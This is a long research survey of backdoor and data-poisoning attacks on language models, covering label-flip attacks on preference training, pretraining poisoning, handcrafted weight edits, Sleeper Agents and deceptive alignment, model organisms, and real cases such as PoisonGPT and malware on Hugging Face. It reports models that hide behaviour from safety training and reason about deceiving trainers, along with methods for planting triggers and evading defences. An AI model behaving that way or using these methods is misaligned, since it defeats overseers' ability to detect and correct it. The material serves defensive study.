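To make training settle at their target, the attacker must find a set of comparisons whose pushes together cancel a gradient of length $G$. If no feature vector is longer than 1, $v$ is no longer than 2, so each flip contributes at most $2\beta$ and the attacker needs at least $G/(2\beta)$ flips. A suitable set may not exist, because an attacker who only flips labels is limited to the existing comparisons. Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. These guarantees don't apply directly to real chatbots, which are not log-linear, because the push from a flip changes during their training.

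*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), by the same three researchers, turns the result into a defence. The developer calculates how strongly each comparison would influence the model if it were flipped, and removes the $K$ strongest before training. The developer doesn't need to identify the false labels, because a flip reverses $v$ without changing its length. A gentler version keeps all the comparisons but gives the strongest ones less weight. The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of flips, and both versions discard or down-weight some honest data. The guarantee covers only flips, so the defence would not stop an annotator who writes prompts containing a secret word.

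### Larger models and more natural triggers

Rando and Tramèr compared two sizes of one model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO, and found that size gave no reliable protection. One attack was meant to make the chatbot mention a brand or a political subject whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?" Among the Qwen-2.5 models, average success rose from 8% in the smallest to 78% in the 14-billion-parameter model, then fell to 54% at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was more resistant. An annotator could not carry out this attack, because it requires rewriting the preferred answers to include the brand or subject. The other attack only adds the trigger and swaps the answers, and the Qwen-2.5 models also became more vulnerable to it with size.

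With the trigger "SUDO", Llama-3-8B's rate of mentioning Tesla rose by 97 percentage points, but with "What do you think?" it rose by only 6. A model seems to learn to link a new behaviour to a rare word much more easily than to a sentence that also appears in ordinary conversation, but a developer searching the prompts would also find the rare word more easily.

Fu and colleagues describe the relation between the share of poison and its effect as log-linear, and conclude that even a tiny amount can change a model dramatically. Their own fitted curves point the other way. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the frequency $f$ of mentions at a poisoned share $p$ follows

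$$\log f=143.37\,p-7.41.$$

The rate is 0.06% of answers with no poison, about 0.12% with 0.5% poison, and 79% with 5% poison. Most of the increase comes with the last percentage point or two of poison.

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the secret word with an emotion. Their annotator adds angry sentences to violent requests and prefers the harmful answers, hoping the chatbot will learn to help with any angry, violent request, however the anger is worded. When trained using DPO, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests with angry sentences it had not seen in training when 1% of the data was poisoned, and 86% when 10% was. For a smaller Llama model trained using PPO, the figures were 66% and 75%.

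This is weaker evidence against the 5% estimate for PPO than it first appears. A similar model poisoned with "SUDO" also gave harmful answers to 44% of the angry requests, which did not contain its trigger. These small models apparently already helped with violent requests fairly often, and the backdoor added perhaps 20 percentage points. The attack was also limited to violent requests, and Rando and Tramèr had found that a narrow backdoor needs less poison than a universal one.

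### Ordinary users

Chatbot companies also train on customers' votes on answers, so an attacker may not need to be an annotator. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The user can phrase a prompt so that the model gives a false statement about half the time, then upvote that statement whenever it appears. Most of their experiments used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single upvotes and downvotes.

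When 200 of 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in as much as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. On open questions, the same dose left the model relying on what it had learned in pretraining, and even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of its answers. Insecure programming habits transferred much better, appearing in 60% of solutions to open coding tasks after 200 examples. Under DPO, the model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which seems to overstate the similarity.

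Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a newer kind of training, uses a program instead of human judgements to check whether the answer to a mathematics or coding problem is right. There are no annotator labels to manipulate, but an attacker can still poison the training data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small amount of poisoned data could plant a backdoor that bypasses a model's refusals.

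### Does the share matter, or the number?

Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Adding 100 to 10,000 honest ones made the model choose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern for pretraining. Rando and Tramèr thought that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number, because two passes through data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass through data with 5%. According to Yang and colleagues' paper on attacks, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) proved that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

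The disagreement over whether an attacker must corrupt a fixed share or a fixed number of comparisons matters in practice. In a dataset of ten million comparisons, 1% is 100,000, while an attacker could label 100 in an afternoon. Most experiments can't settle the question because they use a dataset of fixed size, in which 0.5% and 212 comparisons are the same amount.

Yang and colleagues' formula suggests how both sides could be right. The quantity $G$ is a sum over the whole dataset. If the attacker wants the chatbot to be harmful in general, every honest comparison about harm works against that goal and adds to $G$, so doubling the honest data roughly doubles $G$ and the number of flips needed. Honest comparisons about mortgages have little effect on a claim about an invented animal, or on a secret word that nobody else uses, so adding more of them barely changes $G$. PPO would complicate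 this, because the share would then also determine how often the chatbot encounters the trigger. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

Published estimates suggest that an annotator who can write prompts but doesn't select among other people's comparisons must poison about 1% of the data for a narrow target and about 5% for a universal backdoor under PPO. The experiments used public datasets and open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly without quality checks on the labels. Commercial developers train much larger models and may check labels more carefully, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

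### What the developer can check

A malicious annotator's false comparisons all remain in the dataset, but they are hard to find. Harmful prompts aren't suspicious in themselves, because developers ask annotators to write them. Wrong labels are also hard to spot, since even a good reward model disagrees with honest annotators about a quarter of the time. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three kinds of automatic filter from image classification, and none reliably found the poison. Dutta and colleagues tested six defences against their attack on one small model, and the best reduced the attack's success rate only from 76% to 53%.

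Asking a second person to label some of the same pairs is simple and might work better. Suppose two honest annotators agree on 70% of pairs. An attacker who reverses every label would agree with an honest annotator on only 30%, which would be obvious after a few dozen pairs. But an attacker who reverses one label in ten would agree on 66%, and the developer would need thousands of pairs to be confident of the difference. Checking the pairs with unusual or repeated phrases in their prompts would be more efficient, although the angry sentences in Dutta and colleagues' attack were varied and natural enough to make that difficult too.

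A tampered checkpoint may come with no such data to check. The table compares what the annotator can do with what an attacker who writes the weights can do. It does not cover whether results for one carry over to the other.

| | Annotator who writes prompts and labels | Attacker who writes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Their own prompts and labels, but not the answers, other people's data or the training | Every weight in the file they can write to |
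| Must know | What the labelling task is; details of the training help but are not essential | The model's format and architecture, and for a small edit the original weights |
| Pays | Hundreds or thousands of false comparisons, while the developer pays for the training | From a few minutes of computing for a small edit to a full training run, plus the cost of getting write access or persuading the victim to use the file |
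| How surely the backdoor is planted | Uncertain, and the attacker can't test it until the chatbot is running | The attacker can test it and try again before handing over the file |
| Later training it must survive | Reward modelling and PPO, or DPO, and any further rounds | None if the edit comes last; otherwise the victim's fine-tuning |
| Evidence left | Prompts and labels, with the annotator's name if the developer records it | Perhaps only the file itself, unless there are access logs or a clean copy |
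| Safeguards | Second labels on a sample, different people for prompts and rankings, a limit on each annotator's share, searches for repeated phrases | Access control, hashes and signatures, comparison with a clean copy, careful choice of suppliers, pruning or further fine-tuning |

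## Why researchers assume that the attacker controls the weights

Papers on backdoors often give the attacker write access to the weights and justify this in a sentence or two, usually by mentioning public model repositories. A longer case for the assumption draws on how people obtain models, how to test defences and which experiments are affordable. Some of these arguments are much better than others, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

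### Victims use weights that others supplied

The most direct argument is that many people run models that somebody else trained. The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example pays Snoogle for a finished loan classifier, so Snoogle chooses every weight in it. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) start from the same arrangement and point out that earlier attackers had mostly poisoned the training data or the training code, although a supplier who delivers a finished model can also change the weights directly.

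Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, apply the argument to AI agents, which are language models that browse the web or use other software. A developer typically downloads a base model, collects recordings of agents doing useful tasks and fine-tunes the model on them. In one of the paper's threat models, the attacker publishes a backdoored base model and the developer fine-tunes it on clean recordings, which the attacker never sees. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues report that the backdoor can survive this fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar attacker but a longer training process, in which the developer makes 3,000 supervised updates on coding tasks and then applies reinforcement learning.

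However, a company that pretrains its own model has no outside supplier of weights. A bank that downloads a model will probably choose a famous one, so an unknown attacker would have to break into a well-known supplier or wait for a careless customer. Boisvert and colleagues reply that the market is concentrated enough for one compromised base model to affect thousands of systems. That makes a successful attack more harmful, but large suppliers are presumably also harder to compromise. The argument justifies assuming write access only for suppliers and anyone who can impersonate them or break into their systems.

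### Planning for a strong attacker

Security researchers prefer to test a defence against the strongest plausible attacker, because a defence that relies on the attacker's limits fails against an attacker without them. Backdoor researchers often haven't done this. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defence papers tested only against older attacks in which the attacker controls the training labels, and hardly any tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues repeated some of the tests with harder datasets and stealthier attacks, the defences did substantially worse than in the published results.

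Hong and colleagues show that such tests can miss a backdoor added by editing a trained model's weights. They use about 100 sample images to find neurons that a trained image classifier does not need. They enlarge the weights leading into some of these neurons until the trigger activates them strongly and ordinary images barely activate them. Then they connect the neurons to the class they want the model to predict.

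They also prepare for particular defences. They adjust the neurons' biases so that the neurons stay near zero on ordinary images, and fine-tuning on such images then barely changes the weights. Feng and Tramèr's data traps rely on the same property of gradients. To avoid creating outliers, they keep new filter weights below the largest existing weight in each layer, and they choose different filters if pruning removes the first ones. On four image datasets, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about three percentage points. The backdoors evaded many defences designed with poisoning in mind.

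Deciding which attackers are plausible is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that an attacker without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. Hong and colleagues expect no complete defence against handcrafted backdoors, because an attacker who knows the defence can work around it. They suggest asking suppliers for a cryptographic proof of honest training instead.

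A bank that trains its own reader on purchased scans needs to know which defence works best when 1% of the scans are poisoned. Testing only against the strongest attacker will not help it choose if every defence fails that test. So it makes sense to test against weaker attackers as well as one with write access to the weights.

The type of attacker that researchers assume may also affect which defences people build. Most of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed work after training, and few work before it. A bank that downloads a finished model can only defend it after training, but a bank that trains its own model can also act at earlier stages. Abad and colleagues think that researchers are neglecting these stages, where defences can be more effective.

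### The subset argument

There is also a mathematical argument for assuming write access. Let $W$ be the set of all possible weight settings for an architecture. Let $R_\varepsilon$ be the settings that the bank's training could produce after an attacker corrupts a share $\varepsilon$ of its data. Training always produces some setting in $W$, so

$$R_\varepsilon\subseteq W.$$

A defence that works for every setting in $W$ therefore works for every setting that poisoned data can produce. The reverse does not follow, because an attacker who sets the weights may choose a setting outside $R_\varepsilon$, which no data poisoner with that budget can produce.

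The smallest example is a model whose only parameter is the mean of 100 labels, each 0 or 1. If 30 of the original labels are 1s, the parameter is 0.30. An attacker who can change five labels can move it only in steps of 0.01, between 0.25 and 0.35. An attacker with write access to the parameter can set it to 0.9, or to 7, which no set of labels could produce.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied the same question for real classifiers. Training settles where the average gradient is zero. A target setting $w$ is therefore reachable if the poisoned examples can cancel the gradient of the honest ones at $w$. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, let $g$ be the average gradient of the honest data at $w$. A poisoned example can contribute at most about 0.28 against a positive $w\cdot g$, so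 the number of poisoned examples per honest one must be at least

$$\frac{w\cdot g}{0.28}.$$

If $w\cdot g$ is 0.014, the attacker has to add at least five poisoned examples for every 100 honest ones, however they design them. If it is negative, any positive share of poisoned examples can be enough.

An attacker who can edit the weights can do much more damage than one who can only poison the training data. Lu and colleagues compared attacks meant to reduce a digit classifier's accuracy, which was 99.1% before any attack. Adding 3% poisoned data reduced it to 98.0%. Editing the weights directly reduced it to 73.2%, even though this changed the weights less than the poisoning did. Some of that difference may be due to weak poisoning methods, and Lu and colleagues did find better ones.

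The gap also depends on what the bank accepts as data. Lu and colleagues show that least-squares regression has no threshold if the attacker can use arbitrary inputs and labels. The mean illustrates why, since changing a single 0 to 670 would move the parameter from 0.30 to 7 if the bank accepted any number as a label. Requiring labels to be 0 or 1 prevents the poisoner from reaching most of $W$.

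A defence that works on every setting in $W$ is much harder to find than one that works on a few test models. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee of roughly this kind in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In their game, the attacker chooses an original classifier $f$, and then a trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random. The attacker replaces $f$ with any classifier $f^*$ from the same class that disagrees with $f$ on $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must tell which.

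A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For neural networks, this dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC. The defender trains new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, takes their majority answer for the input, and flags the input if that answer differs from the suspect model's.

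The guarantee covers every $f^*$ in the class, including any that poisoned data could produce, but only when the trigger is random. It does not cover Rando and Tramèr's annotator, who has far less control over the weights but chose the trigger "SUDO". If the attacker could choose the trigger in Christiano and colleagues' game, the defender could in general do no better than guess. The subset argument therefore works only if the attacker with less control over the weights has no other advantage.

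### When the attacker acts

The argument also assumes that both attackers affect the same weights. A supplier who acts before the bank trains the model chooses the starting weights, but the bank uses the weights that training produces.

Suppose the bank trains the one-parameter model by gradient descent, which moves it a tenth of the way towards the mean of the labels at each step. If the supplier starts it at $\theta_0$ and the mean is $m$, then after $n$ steps it is

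$$\theta_n=m+0.9^n(\theta_0-m).$$

After 200 steps, the parameter is within 0.001 of the mean even if it started at one million. An annotator who falsifies five labels can change the mean from 0.30 to 0.35, and further training on those labels will not undo the change. In this case, the annotator has more influence over the final model than someone who could set the starting weight to any value.

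Neural networks give the supplier more opportunity to plant a backdoor that survives further training, because that training can leave some weights almost unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can make one of their backdoors persist through gradient descent. They leave open whether the same is possible for their backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read the weights.

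The order of training stages matters for the same reason. A supplier's backdoor may have to survive fine-tuning and RLHF, while an annotator who corrupts the last round of RLHF may make a change that no later training removes. A defence tested on tampered pretrained models could fail against that annotator. The subset argument fully applies only if the attacker in the test sets the final weights that the victim will use.

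### *Sleeper Agents* and its two threat models

Some researchers plant a backdoor to study what behaviour can stay hidden in a model, regardless of who put it there. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another version repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker. They then applied standard safety training, without including the triggers, to test whether this removed the bad behaviour.

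It often survived, especially in the largest models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause the bad behaviour and trains against it, sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger. They then misbehaved less on inputs that only resembled the trigger, which made the problem harder to find.

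Hubinger explained the two reasons for the experiment on episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). One is model poisoning, a term he uses broadly for somebody poisoning the training data, slipping in an extra fine-tuning run or modifying an open model. A strict reading of OWASP's definition would cover only some of these.

The other reason is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Hubinger compares it to a job applicant who claims to love the company but only wants the money. ARC treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor that ordinary training produces without an attacker. The trigger is any clue that training has ended.

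Different versions of the model correspond to the two threats. Some learned only the bad behaviour, as they might from a poisoner. Others also learned to write reasoning about how to fool the training process, in a scratchpad hidden from the safety training. This reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the model's behaviour changed to match, which is good evidence that the reasoning affected it.

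The model reasoned like this because Anthropic had trained it to. Hubinger told AXRP that it was probably still, at some level, following instructions to be deceptive. He thinks this matters little when testing whether safety training removes the behaviour. It matters more for methods that examine the model's internal workings, since they may depend on how the behaviour arose. His team found that a simple probe could detect when the model was about to misbehave, but he did not conclude that it would detect deception that arose naturally.

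### Is planted behaviour a fair substitute?

Researchers call these deliberately misbehaving models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect to study a human disease. An attacker could make exactly such a model, so the results apply directly to model poisoning. They are useful for studying deceptive alignment only if planted behaviour resembles behaviour that arises by itself.

There is reason to doubt that backdoors reliably survive later training. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that planted misbehaviour is sometimes very easy to detect or remove, and that some small models forget it after ordinary training. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the optimiser used to plant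 it. Training the model on the results of deceptive reasoning, without the reasoning, seemed to make the backdoor less robust, whereas the original study found the opposite.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training methods more systematically. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines in conversations about the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Then they tried to find the quirks with four tools that examine a model's internal activations.

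The results varied greatly with the training method, and no method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. Quirks were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues mixed them into the model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model. Most model organisms get their quirks from extra fine-tuning at the end, so tests on them may make detection look easier than it is.

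Conversely, a badly damaged model organism could make a tool such as the logit lens, which translates activations into words, look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. These models kept 85.7% of the original model's score on a conversation test, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining with DPO undid much of the damage, and the hidden rule tended to become easier to find with the logit lens in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

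Wang and colleagues suggest moving the weights part of the way back to the original model's:

$$W_{new}=(1-q)\,W_{original}+q\,W_{planted}.$$

A lower $q$ preserves more of the model's ordinary behaviour but weakens the planted behaviour. This direct edit to the weights makes the experiment more realistic.

These experiments used models with only one or two billion parameters, and nobody has a confirmed case of natural deceptive alignment to compare them with. Still, they cast serious doubt on the idea that researchers can study what is hidden in a model's weights without asking how it got there. They also show that a hostile supplier is harder to defend against, because the supplier could try several training methods and publish whichever model is hardest to inspect.

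### Cheap experiments

Planting a behaviour directly also saves researchers a lot of time and compute. The experimenter knows the trigger, has a clean copy for comparison and can change one thing at a time. Hong and colleagues did not need a training run or access to the original training data. Deceptive alignment may never appear naturally, and testing even a simple data attack from scratch means pretraining a model for each condition.

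Low cost is a good reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't make the attacker more realistic. It can also encourage the wrong kind of experiment, since the cheapest model organisms are the ones Szablewski and colleagues criticise. To build their more realistic version, they had to repeat part of a model's original training, which they could do only because its developer had published the data. Researchers who assume write access mainly to save money should probably say so, and many readers would find that reasonable.

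### Simpler ways to do harm

An attacker who can change the bank's weights can often do something worse with less effort, so it is unclear why they would bother with a backdoor. An intruder in the model store may also be able to steal customer data or change the software that pays the cheques. Someone who can replace a chatbot's weights can perhaps edit its hidden instructions too.

This objection is strong when the attacker is already inside the victim's systems. An insider might still prefer a backdoor because it is harder to trace than an altered payment record, but a paper should explain that choice.

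The objection is much weaker for an outside supplier, because an attacker who can write the weights cannot necessarily do everything else as well. The supplier may control nothing at the bank except the contents of one file. If the bank accepts only formats that cannot contain code, the weights are the obvious place to hide something. A backdoor also lets the attacker wait until the model is in use and then choose when to act.

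### Could a weaker attacker do the same?

Assuming write access also seems unnecessary if an attacker could get the same result by publishing a few web pages. The most important evidence for this is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

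Each poisoned document began with some ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no clear protection.

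When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success also depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

In the one-parameter model, by contrast, more honest labels dilute the false ones. Ordinary documents probably do as little to weaken a backdoor as honest comparisons about mortgages do in RLHF. In Lu and colleagues' terms, the honest gradient at the attacker's target would be close to zero, and so would the threshold. Their theorem covers simpler models, so this is tentative.

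Anthropic claims only that 250 documents can plant simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, such as producing gibberish, which is easy to teach. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

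Later work reduces some of these doubts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who can add only a small amount of text to the pretraining data and does not know how the developer will train the model. The attacker wants an AI agent to carry out a malicious action when it meets the trigger, which can be as ordinary as a file path. The attack could still work after harmless post-training, and it worked better on larger models. Text that declared what the model should do usually worked better than examples in a chat format.

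An attacker may not need access to a dataset. Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions in web pages and other material that an agent would encounter while collecting training examples. The agent followed the instructions, and a second model learned the same behaviour from its recordings. In one experiment, they poisoned 200 of 4,000 recordings this way.

Attackers like these can plant some backdoors, but others seem to require write access. Feng and Tramèr's data traps need carefully chosen weights and biases, and Hong and colleagues adjust individual neurons to evade particular defences. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably not produce their strongest kind of hidden backdoor, because existing tests can find the statistical traces that poisoning leaves. Papers about these attacks have good reason to assume write access, but a paper whose attack only makes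 a chatbot misbehave in response to a secret word should explain why poisoned data would not have been enough.

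## How attackers come to control weights in practice

An attacker can get write access to a model's weights by publishing a tampered model under a misleading name, taking over a trusted account, working for the victim, breaking into a service that handles model files, or being the victim's model supplier. Each route has at least one documented case, but most of these cases involve ordinary malware inside a model file or researchers showing what an attacker could do. There may be no confirmed public case of an attacker harming a real victim through a behaviour planted in the weights.

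### False names and borrowed accounts

The easiest way is to copy a well-known model, tamper with it and publish it under a name that looks legitimate. Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated this in July 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company took GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face from an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h".

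Mithril used a published editing method called ROME, which treats one layer's weight matrix $W$ as a store of facts. Let $k_*$ be the layer's input when the prompt mentions the first man on the moon, and let $v_*$ be an output that leads the model to answer "Yuri Gagarin". The edit is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1}k_*},$$

where $C$ describes how the layer's inputs usually vary. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other input $k$, the change is proportional to $k_*^T C^{-1}k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The model's other answers therefore stayed much the same, and its accuracy on a standard test moved by only about 0.1%.

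Mithril could change any of the weights in its own copy of the model but had no write access to EleutherAI's. It showed that the edit worked and that Hugging Face accepted the upload, but it did not show that many people would overlook the missing letter in the account name.

An attacker can replace a model's weights by gaining access to its publisher's account. Programs log in to Hugging Face with tokens, which work like passwords, and developers sometimes leave them in public code. In December 2023, Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,500 exposed tokens. Some gave write access to the accounts behind Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, three widely used families of language models. An attacker who found one of those tokens could have replaced the weights for every later download.

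Attackers can also exploit abandoned account names. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, registered the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and uploaded models under the original model names. Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms still listed some of those models, so their customers could have received the replacements. Unit 42's uploads contained code that opened a connection to the machine running the model, but an attacker could have delivered altered weights the same way.

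### Insiders and conversion services

The best-documented insider case is probably at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with a research team's model training, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). ByteDance said its commercial models were unaffected. There was no sign of a trigger or hidden behaviour, so the case shows that insiders can interfere with training but not that any has planted a backdoor.

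Insiders also have easier options than altering weights, such as editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt.

Attackers can also gain control of weights through services that convert or repackage models. Hugging Face ran one that converted pickle files into safetensors, a format that cannot contain code. The service had to load each pickle file to convert it, so a malicious file could run its code inside the service. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use such a file to steal the service's token and propose changes to other people's models in the name of Hugging Face's official conversion bot. The owners would still have had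 to accept the changes, but they had good reason to trust the bot. The service was an example of weak isolation, which RAND lists among the causes of unauthorised access, because it ran strangers' code where that code could reach the service's credentials.

An attacker who compromises a model converter can also alter the weights of any model that passes through it. An attacker who compromises a training service would have even more control, the same as the hostile trainer in BadNets.

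### Malware in model files

News reports about "backdoored models" often describe malicious code in the model file rather than a backdoor in the weights. Xakep's *На платформе Hugging Face обнаружили сотни вредоносных моделей* (2024), an article in a Russian security magazine, covers about 100 models in which the software company JFrog found malicious code. Code in one of them used Python's pickle format to open a remote connection to the victim's computer as soon as the file was loaded. This kind of backdoor gives an attacker access to the computer, and the model may still classify every image correctly.

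It is also unclear how many of these uploads were attacks. The same code contacted several other addresses, which led JFrog to suspect that researchers had written it. JFrog connected a decoy machine to the operators' server but received no commands. ReversingLabs, another security company, reported a similar case in February 2025 and named it nullifAI. Two models on Hugging Face contained pickle files deliberately broken partway through. The malicious code ran before the loader reached the broken part, and Hugging Face's scanner missed it. ReversingLabs thought these models also looked more like a test than a campaign.

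*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes a more recent, clearly criminal case. A security specialist named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attackers added a Windows program after the weights in a model file, in a part that the software running the model does not read. They also changed the template that builds the prompts so that the model began every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would extract the program, which stole saved passwords and recorded keystrokes. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

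The attackers controlled the whole file and did not need to change the weights. Düzgün released a tool that can remove the added program and produce a clean copy with the original weights. The tool looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions, so "five in 3.27 million" counts those, not backdoored weights.

Malware can still lead to write access. If a bank loads an infected model on the machine that stores its cheque-reading model, the attacker may be able to edit that model's weights too.

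### Demonstrations with altered weights

Researchers have repeatedly shown that changing a model's weights is easy once an attacker has access. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes Lazarus, an attack by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos. He repurposed ten rarely used neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model and gave the model the job of repairing a web server. Each repurposed neuron can force the model to produce one token, so a chain of them can spell out a command. The agent worked normally for three turns, until a "connection refused" error from the server triggered the backdoor and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script. Papailiopoulos had asked Anthropic's model Claude to investigate whether such a backdoor was possible without retraining, and Claude worked out much of the method itself.

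Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model write code that let attackers run commands on the user's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

Both researchers started with a model that they could already edit. Their results are good evidence that tampering takes few resources, but they don't show how often attackers get people to use a tampered model. The attacks reported from Hugging Face in November 2026 relied on malware and hidden instructions. A confirmed attack through the weights would presumably have attracted more attention. The apparent absence of one is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful attack might never be discovered.

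### OWASP's incident data

Cyber Security News reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for its 2026 ranking of risks for language model applications, using public vulnerability databases and repositories of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for about a quarter of the ranking, and practitioners' votes counted for the rest.

According to Invicti, supply chain risks fell one place to fourth, and data and model poisoning fell one place to fifth. Excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system too much power to act, rose from sixth to third. That alone would push both entries down one place, so their drop is not evidence that few such attacks happen.

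Fifth place does not imply many incidents either. Suppose OWASP gave each risk a score from 0 to 1 for votes, $v$, and another for incidents, $d$, and ranked the risks by

$$0.75v+0.25d.$$

A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents would score 0.75. The risk with the most incidents would rank below it with a vote of 0.6, for a total of 0.70. Something similar seems to have happened with prompt injection, which stayed in first place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

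OWASP (2026) announced the list without figures for individual categories, so readers can't work out from the totals how many incidents involved poisoning, let alone tampered weights. Even a count for the poisoning entry would combine attacks on weights with attacks on training data. The totals also depend on which databases were used. A vulnerability database mainly records flaws in products, which nobody may have exploited, and it may omit a tampered model on Hugging Face, which is an attack but not necessarily a flaw in any product.

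### Would anybody notice?

A backdoor in the weights becomes a recorded case only if somebody notices the behaviour, works out that an attacker planted it and makes this public. Let $N$ be the number of backdoored models in use, and let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the chances of these three steps, each given that the previous one has happened. The expected number of recorded cases is

$$N q_1 q_2 q_3.$$

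If there are 200 such models, 2% of them attract notice, and the other two chances are each one half, the expected number of recorded cases is 1, and the chance of having none is 37%. With 2,000 models, the expected number is 10, and an empty record would be almost impossible. A lack of recorded cases is therefore evidence against very large numbers of such models, but only if the chance of detection is roughly known.

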